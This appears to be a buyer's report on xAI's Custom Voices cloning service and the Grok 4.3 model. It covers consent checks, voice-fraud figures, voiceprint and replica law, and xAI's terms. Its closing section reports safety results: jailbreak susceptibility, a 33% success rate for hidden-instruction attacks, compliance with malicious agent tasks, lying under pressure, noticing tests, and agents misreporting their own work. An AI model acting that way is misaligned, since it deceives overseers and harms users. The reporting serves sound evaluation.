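Enterprise customers can create a voice through the API by uploading an audio file. According to xAI's documentation, last updated on 15 October 2026, the request only has to contain the file. Customers can add labels such as a name, accent or age, but there is no field for a passphrase or a consent recording. The list of errors covers recordings that are too long and customers without an enterprise contract, but not a speaker who doesn't match.

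This is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, where xAI said every custom voice goes through both checks. An uploaded file is also an existing recording, which xAI said customers couldn't use. The upload route doesn't seem to be an exception added later, because it already appears in an early copy of the documentation.

xAI may check consent in some other way. It could vet enterprise customers before giving them access, review uploads afterwards, or make the customer responsible by contract. The terms from June 2025 banned customers from violating other people's privacy rights, but a ban of this kind relies on the customer's honesty. Until xAI explains what happens to uploads, buyers should assume that the two checks apply only to voices made in the console.

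A company that uses this route should therefore collect its own evidence of consent. For example, the maker of a bedtime story app that receives recordings from thousands of parents it doesn't know could ask each parent to read a new sentence stating what the voice is for, compare that clip with the sample, and have an employee listen to doubtful cases. The company should also ask xAI in writing which checks it runs on uploaded files.

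### What other companies require

OpenAI accepts uploaded voice samples and still asks for the speaker's consent. The customer first uploads a recording in which the speaker claims to own the voice and adds, "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model." OpenAI provides this statement in 16 languages and rejects a recording that departs from the script. The customer then uploads the voice sample with the ID of the consent recording, and OpenAI rejects the sample if the speakers don't match.

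OpenAI's statement is much clearer about consent than xAI's example phrase, but xAI's console checks the phrase live, while OpenAI accepts a file that the speaker could have recorded earlier. OpenAI's guide doesn't give error rates either.

Many companies have asked for much less. In March 2025, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* by Consumer Reports assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports researchers could "easily create" clones from publicly available audio with four of the six products, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

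Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked users to tick a box or otherwise state that they had the right to clone the voice, Claburn reported in The Register. Descript and Resemble AI tried to confirm consent, although Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that their methods weren't foolproof. Descript, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a name and an email address to open an account.

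A tick box may help a company defend itself after a complaint, but it does little to prevent misuse. Lovo's terms require written consent from everyone whose voice a customer clones, but the company doesn't seem to check for it, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. Two voice actors have sued Lovo, alleging that it used their voices without permission.

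The assessment was small and relied partly on what companies said about themselves, and not all of them replied. It came out more than a year before Custom Voices, and some of the companies may have improved their checks since. There seems to be no newer review of this kind.

It still provides a useful standard. Consumer Reports told the US Senate in May 2025 that having the speaker read a consent script and collecting information that identifies the customer were basic precautions. xAI's console comes close to the first and does more than the four weakest products did. As xAI documents it, the upload route does not even require the customer to tick a box, though enterprise customers have a contract with xAI, so they are not anonymous.

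### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that people often can't recognise a fake voice, which would make consent checks more important. Both experiments used clones from ElevenLabs, so they show what commercial cloning could do by then, but not how convincing xAI's clones are.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans from short recordings. In the first part of the study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were artificial. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person".

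| Pair of clips | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The third result shows that the listeners were paying attention and could tell similar people apart. They accepted the clones because the clones sounded like the speakers.

In the second part, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time, half of them artificial, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, so a long conversation might give a listener more evidence.

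In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners labelled voice clones as human almost as often as real voices. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, each reading one sentence, and labelled 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones as human. A second group of 50 also heard 40 artificial voices that weren't copies of anyone. This group labelled 72 per cent of the real voices and 70 per cent of the clones as human, but only 39 per cent of the other artificial voices.

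The clones in this study had some advantages. The researchers made each one from about four minutes of speech and replaced clips with obvious faults. They also removed breaths and background noise from both real and artificial clips, which took away some clues that listeners might normally use. However, a criminal can also discard bad clips.

The study also found that convincing clones make people doubt real voices. Listeners labelled 81 per cent of the real voices as human when the only artificial voices were the less realistic ones, but 62 per cent when the same recordings appeared alongside clones. If a bank warns its customers about cloned voices, some of them might therefore hang up on its real staff.

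Neither experiment reproduced a fraudulent phone call. The listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a mother has years of experience hearing her daughter's voice. But she may be frightened, on a poor line, and under pressure to act at once. The experiments don't show which of these effects is stronger.

### What the fraud figures show

Scammers have deceived some victims in this way. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes one case and reports a marketing professor's advice that every family should agree on a safe word. The professor, who studies voice and persuasion, says a familiar voice lowers people's defences. A safe word works however good the clone is, because the caller has to know something that isn't in any recording.

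Official US figures for 2025 show that impersonation is a very large problem, but only a small part of it is attributed specifically to cloned voices. The table's first row comes from the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, and the others from the FBI (2026).

| Type of fraud | Reported losses in 2025 | How much involved cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| All imposter scams | $3.5 billion | Unknown |
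| Impersonation of government officials | $797.9 million | Unknown, but complaints that mentioned AI made up only $7.1 million |
| All complaints that mentioned AI | $893.3 million | Unknown |
| Investment scams that mentioned AI | $632.0 million | Unknown; also includes fake videos and chat messages |
| Fraudulent payment requests to businesses that mentioned AI | $30.3 million | Unknown; also includes fake emails |
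| Calls that imitate a relative in distress | Over $5 million | All of it, according to the victims |

The rows overlap and some victims report to both agencies, so adding the amounts would count some losses twice. The $3.5 billion is a particularly poor measure of voice cloning. It rose by nearly 20 per cent in a year, but the FTC links part of the growth in government impersonation to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. In March 2025, Axios reported that the FTC had no specific data on voice cloning scams.

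The clearest figure is the $5 million for distress calls. That is about 0.6 per cent of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI:

5 / 893.3 ≈ 0.006

The true cost of voice cloning is probably higher. Cloned voices also appear in fake investment advertisements and payment requests, but the FBI doesn't separate voice from text and video in those cases. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article from a security news site, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because many victims never report a fraud or don't realise that it involved AI.

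Some errors inflate the FBI's figures instead. A grandfather who paid a caller claiming to be his grandson may believe he heard a cloned voice when it was an actor on a bad line. The figures come from complaints, and in most cases nobody can examine the call afterwards. There is also no public figure for fraud committed with xAI's voices, so the FBI's totals can't show whether xAI's checks work.

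### Whether xAI's service adds to the risk

When Custom Voices came out, Social Media Today argued that the process "isn't adding any major new safety risks" because cloning is already easy and AI will lead to more deepfakes anyway. It added that xAI could even claim to improve safety by requiring a real person to supply and approve the recording.

This argument has considerable merit, because a determined criminal whom xAI turned away would have plenty of alternatives. Lavan and colleagues made their convincing clones with a cheap commercial product that took little effort to use. Anyone with the right hardware can also run an open model on their own machine, where no company checks for consent.

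But some people who misuse voice cloning are neither determined nor technically skilled. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues describe how a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which cost as little as $5 a month. A live check of the speaker would have been a serious obstacle, because the president would not have read out the phrase. The magician might have found another tool, but some people would give up, and others would leave more evidence.

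Claburn reported that the Consumer Reports assessor accepted that open models complicate matters but still thought company safeguards worthwhile. That seems the better view. If every company dropped its checks because a rival had none, cloning a stranger's voice would become easier everywhere.

The argument that xAI adds little risk is strongest for voices made in the console, where the speaker has to take part. It is weaker for the upload route, which could make large-scale cloning without consent easy if xAI has no other check. xAI limits that route to enterprise customers, which probably keeps out most casual misuse. This restriction gives less protection when a legitimate company's own users supply the recordings, or when an employer reuses a former employee's voice.

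## Checking where and how a cloned voice may lawfully be used

xAI offers Custom Voices only in the United States, and not in Illinois. xAI's October 2026 guide to the service gives no reason for either limit. It also doesn't explain whether the limits depend on where the customer, the speaker or the listener is. A company in Ohio might want to clone an employee who works from home in Chicago, or play an Ohio employee's clone to callers in Chicago. The first is riskier, because the Illinois law that probably explains the exclusion protects people whose voices a company analyses.

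A customer in either position should ask xAI for a written answer. xAI's acceptable use policy, published under the name SpaceXSI (2026), bans customers from offering xAI's services in regions where xAI doesn't offer them itself.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) regulates physical data that can identify a person, including voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. It doesn't define "voiceprint". An ordinary recording is not normally a voiceprint. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, an article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that making a voiceprint involves analysing features such as pitch, tone and speech patterns to tell one speaker from another.

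Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing one
2. tell the person in writing what it is for and how long the company will keep it
3. get a written release, which can be an electronic signature

An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. The company must also have a public deletion policy and destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Passing the voiceprint to another company usually requires consent too. The company can't sell a voiceprint or "otherwise profit" from it, even with the person's consent.

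The Act doesn't cover government agencies or financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, so a lender, unlike a shop, may be exempt.

People can sue over a breach themselves. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal costs. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a new violation. The state changed the law in August 2024, so repeated collection from one person by the same method now counts only once. Suppose an app had negligently checked the voices of 2,000 users 50 times each without a release:

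- Before the change: 2,000 × 50 × $1,000 = $100 million
- After the change: 2,000 × $1,000 = $2 million

On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the 2024 amendment's reduced limit on damages to lawsuits filed before the change. The court also treated the law's damages amounts as maximums, so a judge can award less, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, but state courts could disagree. The amendment limits damages for collection and disclosure separately, so a company that did both might owe each person more than one award.

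### Why xAI probably excludes Illinois

The Act is the most likely reason for the exclusion, although xAI hasn't confirmed this in its guide or terms. xAI checks consent by comparing the speaker embeddings of two recordings, and these embeddings are very close to the usual description of a voiceprint.

xAI could ask Illinois speakers for a written release. The ban on profiting would be harder to deal with, because xAI charges for speech in the cloned voice. If a court decided that the clone itself was biometric data, no consent form would solve the problem. Whether a clone counts as biometric data is unsettled.

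Other states also regulate voiceprints. Future of Privacy Forum's *Biometrics and Public Policy* (2025) compares the Illinois Act with the laws of Texas and Washington, and quotes Washington's definition, which names voiceprints. In those two states the attorney general enforces the law, whereas in Illinois thousands of people can sue together. That difference would explain why xAI excludes only Illinois.

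### Recent voiceprint cases

The most useful ruling for companies that handle voices is *Delgado v. Meta*, unsealed in June 2026. An Illinois woman accused Meta of taking her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case. According to Barnes & Thornburg, she held that the Act applies if a company could use voice data to identify someone, even if it never does. She didn't decide exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, or whether Meta had broken the law.

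The case is in a California court, so the Act may affect a company even if its offices are elsewhere. Under *Delgado*'s reasoning, a shop may also be at risk if it stores recorded calls under customers' names and its software could match the voices.

Other lawsuits from 2026 concern similar everyday uses. In August, customers sued Walmart over voiceprints it allegedly made from their calls (Kimery, 2026, *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*). In September, Zoom faced a claim that its AI Companion had collected the voiceprints of people in meetings (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*). Both companies can still contest the allegations.

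A group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators has sued companies that build voice AI, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, according to Capitol News Illinois. A related complaint against Nvidia, filed on 12 May, alleges that the company took voiceprints from publicly available recordings and used them to create voice products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that Google and Meta asked judges at the end of July to dismiss the claims against them. The ElevenLabs case is the most relevant to Custom Voices users because ElevenLabs and xAI sell similar services.

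Clear permission can defeat a claim, at least outside Illinois. In September a judge dismissed a California voiceprint lawsuit against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

### Other laws to check

Biometric laws cover measuring a voice, while a second group of laws covers using a copy of it, regardless of who made the copy or how.

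| Law | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Permission for commercial use of a person's voice, real or simulated | In force since 1 July 2024 |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Written consent to use a living person's voice in advertising or trade | In force |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Consent to use a person's voice in advertising or on products | In force |
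| New York and California rules on replica contracts | A specific description of how the company will use the replica, or a lawyer or union for the speaker | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Federal robocall rule | Consent from the person called | Applied to AI voices since 8 February 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Permission for digital replicas throughout the United States | Proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Marking of synthetic audio and disclosure of deepfakes | Start date of 2 August 2026, with a possible delay for older systems |

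Tennessee's law is unusual because it can also apply to the maker of a tool, if the tool's main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. xAI's consent checks should help it argue that Custom Voices has a different purpose. Illinois followed in August 2024 with its own law on digital replicas, according to Music Connection's *Illinois Gov. J.B. Pritzker Signs Digital Replicas Bill Into Law*.

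Employers are most likely to overlook the contract rules. In New York and California, a clause allowing a digital replica is unenforceable if the replica does work the person would otherwise have done, the contract doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. Illinois has a similar rule, which *Public Act 104-0282* applies to new performances from 1 January 2026. A staff handbook clause letting the employer use "recordings for any business purpose" would probably be unenforceable under these rules.

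New York and California also protect the voices of some people who have died. Even if xAI's live check didn't prevent the clone, a publisher that wanted to use a late author's voice would need to find out who holds the rights to it.

Less than three weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services in the United States, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. A business generally needs a person's consent before calling with such a voice, and written consent if the call is for marketing. People can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was deliberate. The rule doesn't apply when the customer calls the business. The US Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the Commission's reading of this law, but a company would take a large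 risk by relying on a court to disagree with the Commission.

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Senators introduced it in July 2024 and again in April 2025, and there is no sign that it has become law. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Until a federal law passes, a company with speakers in several states has to check each state's rules.

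The EU rule can affect an American company if people in the EU hear the audio. The company that provides the AI system must mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. The company that uses the system must tell listeners when audio is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles a real person and could be mistaken for genuine. Work that is obviously creative, which might include an audiobook, needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

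In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that systems on sale before August 2026 have until February 2027 to add the marks. Custom Voices came out in May 2026, so a customer with European listeners should check the final date and ask xAI whether its audio carries a mark. xAI's acceptable use policy bans removing watermarks but doesn't confirm that cloned speech has one.

### What courts have decided about clones

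In the leading American case on commercial voice clones, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accused Lovo of using their voices without permission. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that people who turned out to be Lovo employees hired the actors through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. The actors say Lovo told them the recordings were for internal research. Fredrikson (2025) describes how Lehrman later heard a podcast partly narrated by a copy of his voice. Lovo had allegedly been selling clones of both actors' voices under invented names.

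On 10 July 2025 a federal judge in New York decided which claims could continue:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continued |
| New York's protection of a person's identity | Continued |
| New York consumer protection | Continued |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Copyright | Mostly dismissed |

Copyright was a poor fit because it protects a particular recording, not the sound of the speaker's voice. The identity claim was more promising, and in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), Skadden saw the decision as a sign that New York's existing law can adapt to new technology. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, the law professor Tushnet (2025) saw the case as also a reminder of the danger of hiring freelancers without proper contracts.

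The judge let these claims go ahead on the assumption that the actors' account was true. He didn't decide whether it was true or how much a cloned voice is worth, and he may never do so. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and the judge paused the case on 28 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo estimated its assets at about $245,000. The actors may collect little even if they win, so speakers have good reason to agree on payment and permitted uses before they record.

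A newer case may answer some of these questions. David Greene, a former presenter on the American public radio network NPR, sued Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM, and in October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). That ruling also came at an early stage, so it doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong.

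### Who is responsible under xAI's terms

Nearly all the legal responsibility for a cloned voice falls on the customer. xAI's terms for business customers, last updated on 27 October 2026, have no clause on voice cloning, so the general rules on customers' material apply. The customer promises that, to the best of its knowledge, it has every consent it needs. If a speaker sues xAI because the customer's recording or its use of the clone breached privacy or publicity rights, the customer must defend xAI and pay its losses.

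That payment has no upper limit, but most other claims under the contract are limited to twelve months of fees. The shop that spends $480 a month on live calls could therefore recover at most $5,760 from xAI for an ordinary breach, but it might owe xAI far more if its receptionist sued xAI. xAI promises to protect customers from some intellectual property claims, but not those caused by material the customers uploaded.

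The speaker isn't a party to this contract and gets no rights from it. As between xAI and the customer, the customer owns the recording and the generated speech. The customer gives xAI an irrevocable, worldwide licence to store and process both, but only to provide the service and deal with abuse, safety and compliance. The terms rule out training AI models on this material, subject to the customer's settings and xAI's notices. The customer should therefore check those settings before promising a speaker that nobody will train on the recording.

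The terms do not take away the speaker's rights under state law. A speaker who wants to have the clone deleted or to share in the income needs an agreement with the customer, because only the customer's team can manage the voice.

Under one clause, customers promise not to knowingly submit personal data except through a version of the API where xAI deletes everything within an hour of completing the request. But a named employee's voice is personal data under many privacy laws, and xAI has to store a custom voice for the customer to use it again. Read literally, the clause would put most customers in breach as soon as they made a clone. xAI presumably doesn't intend this, and its separate data processing agreement may deal with it, but a company should get written confirmation from xAI before uploading anything.

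xAI's terms can change quickly. The version from 12 May 2026, eleven days after Custom Voices launched, specifically banned violating people's right to control the use of their voice. The October version leaves this to the acceptable use policy, which bans breaches of publicity rights and deceptive impersonation. The law governing the contract has also changed from Tennessee's to Texas's, though neither choice prevents speakers from relying on the laws of their own state. A company should save a copy of the terms on the day it makes a voice.

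### An employee's voice on the phone line

Suppose a shop in Ohio gets 1,000 calls a month from all over the country and wants its phone line to answer in its receptionist's voice. The safest approach is to follow the strictest state rules from the start, even where they may not apply.

| When | What the shop needs |
|---|---|
| Before the recording | A written notice that explains what the shop and xAI will collect, why, and for how long |
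| Before the recording | The receptionist's signed release, including permission to send the recording to xAI |
| Before the recording | A separate agreement on uses, payment and an end date |
| At the start of every call | A statement that the voice is AI, and a notice if the shop records calls |
| Before any outgoing call | The customer's consent, in writing for marketing |

The agreement with the receptionist should be specific. It could allow "answering incoming calls about orders, deliveries and returns, in English, until 31 December 2027" and exclude advertising, political messages and use by other companies. It should also require her approval for any new use. The model chooses the words in live conversation, so she needs a way to report anything embarrassing or offensive the clone says to callers, and the right to have the clone switched off while the shop investigates.

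The receptionist has good reason to be cautious, because the clone will do work she does now. Illinois lets employers require a biometric release, but requiring a clone would still be unwise. The shop should let her refuse without consequences and pay for her to see a lawyer, which would also make the agreement more secure under the New York and California contract rules. If she refuses, one of xAI's built-in voices would do the same job.

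A simple greeting such as "Hello, I'm the shop's AI assistant, and we record calls" is enough. The clone shouldn't introduce itself by the receptionist's name, because regular customers might believe they were talking to her. xAI's terms ban presenting its output as human, and its acceptable use policy requires users to be open about using AI. The recording notice matters because some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree to being recorded.

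The shop should also turn off any feature that recognises callers by their voices. Otherwise it would need a written release from every caller protected by the Illinois Act, which is hardly practical on a phone line. Suppliers usually make their customers responsible for getting consent, as LiveKit's terms do for both call recording and voiceprints.

The records should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what happened. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, recommends being able to document how a company collected, changed, used, shared, protected and deleted voice data. For the shop, that means keeping:

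- the signed notice, release and agreement
- the date of the recording and the voice ID
- a list of people and programs with access to the API key
- the opening message and the dates when it changed
- customers' consent to outgoing calls
- a record of each new use that the receptionist approved

### When the employee leaves

The agreement should cover what happens to the clone if the receptionist leaves, because xAI's terms don't. The shop should stop using it on her last day unless she has agreed otherwise. The shop might want a few more months to find a replacement, which is reasonable if the agreement includes that period and she is paid for it. A clause letting the shop use her voice forever would be cheap for the shop but unfair to her, and more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

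On the agreed date, the shop should:

1. Switch the phone line to another voice and make a test call.
2. Delete the custom voice at xAI, along with its recording.
3. Delete its own copies of the recording, saved greetings and any clones made with other companies.
4. Ask xAI to confirm that nothing remains, since its terms let it keep some data for safety, legal or abuse investigations.
5. Send the receptionist written confirmation of what the shop has deleted and when.

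The shop should decide separately whether to keep recorded customer calls, because they contain her cloned voice as well as customers' details. It may have to keep some of them for a dispute or tax reasons, and the agreement can allow this while banning any new speech in her voice. The shop should also keep the signed documents and the deletion record for as long as a claim is possible, but it doesn't need a sample of her voice to prove that she once agreed.

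## Checking what is known about the model's safety

xAI has published safety results for the models before and after Grok 4.3, but apparently none for Grok 4.3 itself. A buyer has to rely on Microsoft's findings, on results for the neighbouring models and on tests of its own.

### The missing model card

A *model card*, or system card, is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, safety tests and limits. xAI's *Trust & Safety* says the company publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models. Microsoft's catalogue refers readers to a Grok 4.3 card for details of the risks and safeguards, but there seems to be no public copy, so its date and contents are unknown. xAI may have given the card only to Microsoft, or Microsoft may have reused the text of its Grok 4.20 entry, which has much the same wording.

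AWS also has a "model card" for Grok 4.3, but it describes the model's features and the regions where it is available. Google Cloud links to another model card in its own catalogue, and its customers should check that card for safety results.

xAI has been late with cards before. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without one, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The table compares release dates with the dates on the cards.

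| Model | Release | Date on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (last update) |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, on the API | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026, on the API | No public card found |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

A card for Grok 4.3 could still appear, but this looks unlikely now that xAI has moved on to newer models.

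On 30 April, the day Grok 4.3 reached the API, Musk was asked in court about OpenAI's "safety card". According to an Axios report quoted on Hacker News, he answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI had issued its card for Grok 4.20 three weeks earlier. The remark suggests that Musk didn't know the term, but it is poor evidence of how carefully xAI's staff test their models.

### What Microsoft found

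Microsoft evaluated Grok 4.3 and found it less safe than the other models it had tested in Azure Direct, the selection of models it hosts, manages and sells. Grok 4.3 was more likely to produce harmful content, including text that is hateful, sexual or violent or that glorifies self-harm. It was also more vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Microsoft describes the difference in jailbreak success as significant.

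The written findings don't name the other models or give any rates. Microsoft puts the rates in a separate set of benchmarks. The comparison covers only models that Microsoft chose to sell, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.3 is the least safe model on the market.

Microsoft requires customers to add safety instructions to the system message and to use its content filter, Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft warns that these measures will probably not remove all the risks and tells customers to run their own tests before going live. xAI's *Microsoft Foundry*, a setup guide, calls the same filter "optional". Customers should follow Microsoft's stricter rule, since they are using its service.

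With Grok 4.1, Microsoft applied a safety prompt that customers couldn't switch off. Companies that buy Grok 4.3 directly from xAI get neither that prompt nor Microsoft's filter. xAI runs its own checks, but buyers should consider adding a separate filter, especially if the public can type messages to the model.

### What xAI tested on Grok 4.20

xAI's closest published results are in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The figures below are for the ordinary version of Grok 4.20, which uses a single agent.

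| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests in chat | Complied with 0%, after rounding |
| Refusal | Harmful requests with a jailbreak from the user | Complied with 1% |
| Refusal | Malicious jobs for an agent (AgentHarm) | Complied with 30% |
| Manipulation | Hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 33% of attacks succeeded |
| Honesty | Questions under pressure to lie (MASK) | Lied on 27% |
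| Honesty | Questions with a misleading hint | Changed its answer on 4% |
| Dangerous knowledge | Biology questions (WMDP) | 91% correct; human baseline 61% |
| Dangerous knowledge | Virology laboratory problems (VCT) | 54% correct; human baseline 22% |
| Dangerous knowledge | Hacking challenges (CyBench) | Solved 53% |

**Refusal.** The chat test has several thousand requests in six languages, and another AI model judges whether Grok helped. A rate that rounds to 0.00 can be as high as half a per cent, or about 15 answers in 3,000. Grok 4.20 did much worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model working as an agent will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment. It complied with nearly a third of them. A company therefore can't assume that a model that refuses harmful requests in chat will also refuse them when it works as an agent.

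According to its catalogue, Microsoft also found Grok 4.20 less safe than the other models it sells. xAI's own chat scores were near-perfect, probably because the two companies were looking for different things. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, but not merely sensitive or controversial ones. Microsoft also counts hateful or sexual text, much of which is legal but which a shop would also want to avoid.

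**Manipulation.** AgentDojo places instructions from an attacker in the material an agent reads, like those that could be hidden in a web page. One attack in three succeeded. If an agent met five such attacks and each had the same independent chance, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.67^5 ≈ 0.86

Real attacks aren't independent, because an attacker can repeat whatever worked last time.

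**Honesty.** The MASK benchmark compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with the belief it states when asked separately. Grok 4.20's dishonesty rate was 27 per cent, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4.

xAI also measured overconfidence by asking for a confidence level with each answer. It sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

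calibration error = √(sum of each group's share × (confidence − accuracy)²)

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in half of its answers but gets only 60 per cent of them right. It is 50 per cent confident in the other half and gets 40 per cent right:

1. 0.5 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.05
2. √0.05 ≈ 0.22

Grok 4.20 scored 0.19, much better than Grok 4's 0.58 but still far from the ideal of zero. People therefore can't safely use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

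The tests of dangerous knowledge measure what the model could do without safeguards, so a high score is a reason for stronger protection. xAI responded with filters that block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. It also warns that the human baselines probably understate what specialists can do. The card contains at least one inconsistency. Its text puts Grok 4.20 below the human baseline on a set of gene cloning problems, but its table gives Grok 67 per cent and people 60 per cent.

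xAI also put the model through simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In 9 per cent of these audits Grok 4.20 said that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, and it may not always mention what it has noticed.

### What may not carry over to Grok 4.3

None of these figures can be applied directly to Grok 4.3, because the two models differ in ways that matter for safety, including their accuracy and hallucination rates. Grok 4.3 is also much better at office tasks, so if it accepted the same share of malicious jobs, it would probably complete more of them.

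The reasoning setting could also affect safety. xAI trained Grok 4.20 on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy before it answers. If Grok 4.3 was trained similarly, its refusals might be weaker with reasoning off, a setting some customers will choose for speed. xAI has published nothing on this, so a company should run its safety tests at the reasoning level it plans to use.

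The filters may also vary between services. Microsoft's findings are at least about Grok 4.3 itself, and they give no reason to think xAI fixed Grok 4.20's problems before releasing the new model.

### What the later cards added

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced separate results for child safety, self-harm, political and factual bias, and weapons. It also has a test of particular interest to anyone using agents, which compares what the model says it has done with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5's claims were fully true 84 per cent of the time, so about one in six wasn't. Claude Opus 4.8 managed 59 per cent, but this is xAI's own unpublished test.

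xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) added longer jailbreak attempts that build up over many messages. Some results improved from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 and others got worse. All the figures below are failure rates.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreaks over long conversations | – | 1.0% |
| Harmful or borderline hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
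| Self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

The dishonesty rates are far below Grok 4.20's 27 per cent, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. It is impossible to tell from the cards how much of the fall is real.

Neither card has results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the tests on which Grok 4.20 accepted 30 per cent of malicious jobs and followed 33 per cent of hidden instructions. The simulated audits are missing too. A company can't tell whether xAI fixed these weaknesses or stopped reporting them. The later cards include Grok 4.3 only in tests of ability, such as office work, not in tests of safety.

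Five days after releasing Grok 4.6, xAI corrected its published scores for self-harm, dishonesty and hacking requests. Anyone who relies on a model card should save a copy and note the revision date.

### xAI's own rules for releasing a model

When Grok 4.3 came out, the rules in force were those xAI (2025) had set out at the end of December in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. They cover two kinds of danger: people using Grok to cause serious harm, and people losing control of the model. The framework sets two numerical limits for release:

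- The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.
- It must lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions.

The second limit is very loose. Grok 4 passed it despite lying 43 per cent of the time, and a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would also pass. There is no limit for hidden instructions or malicious agent jobs, the two areas most relevant to a business that wants an agent. xAI also allows itself to release a model if it judges that the benefits outweigh a risk found in a test.

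xAI (2026) replaced this version on 30 June. The new one has four categories of risk, adding cyberattacks and manipulation as categories of their own, and promises a full assessment at least once a year. It refers to risk tiers and thresholds, but its section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable contains no numbers. Outsiders therefore have less to check xAI's decisions against than they had in December.

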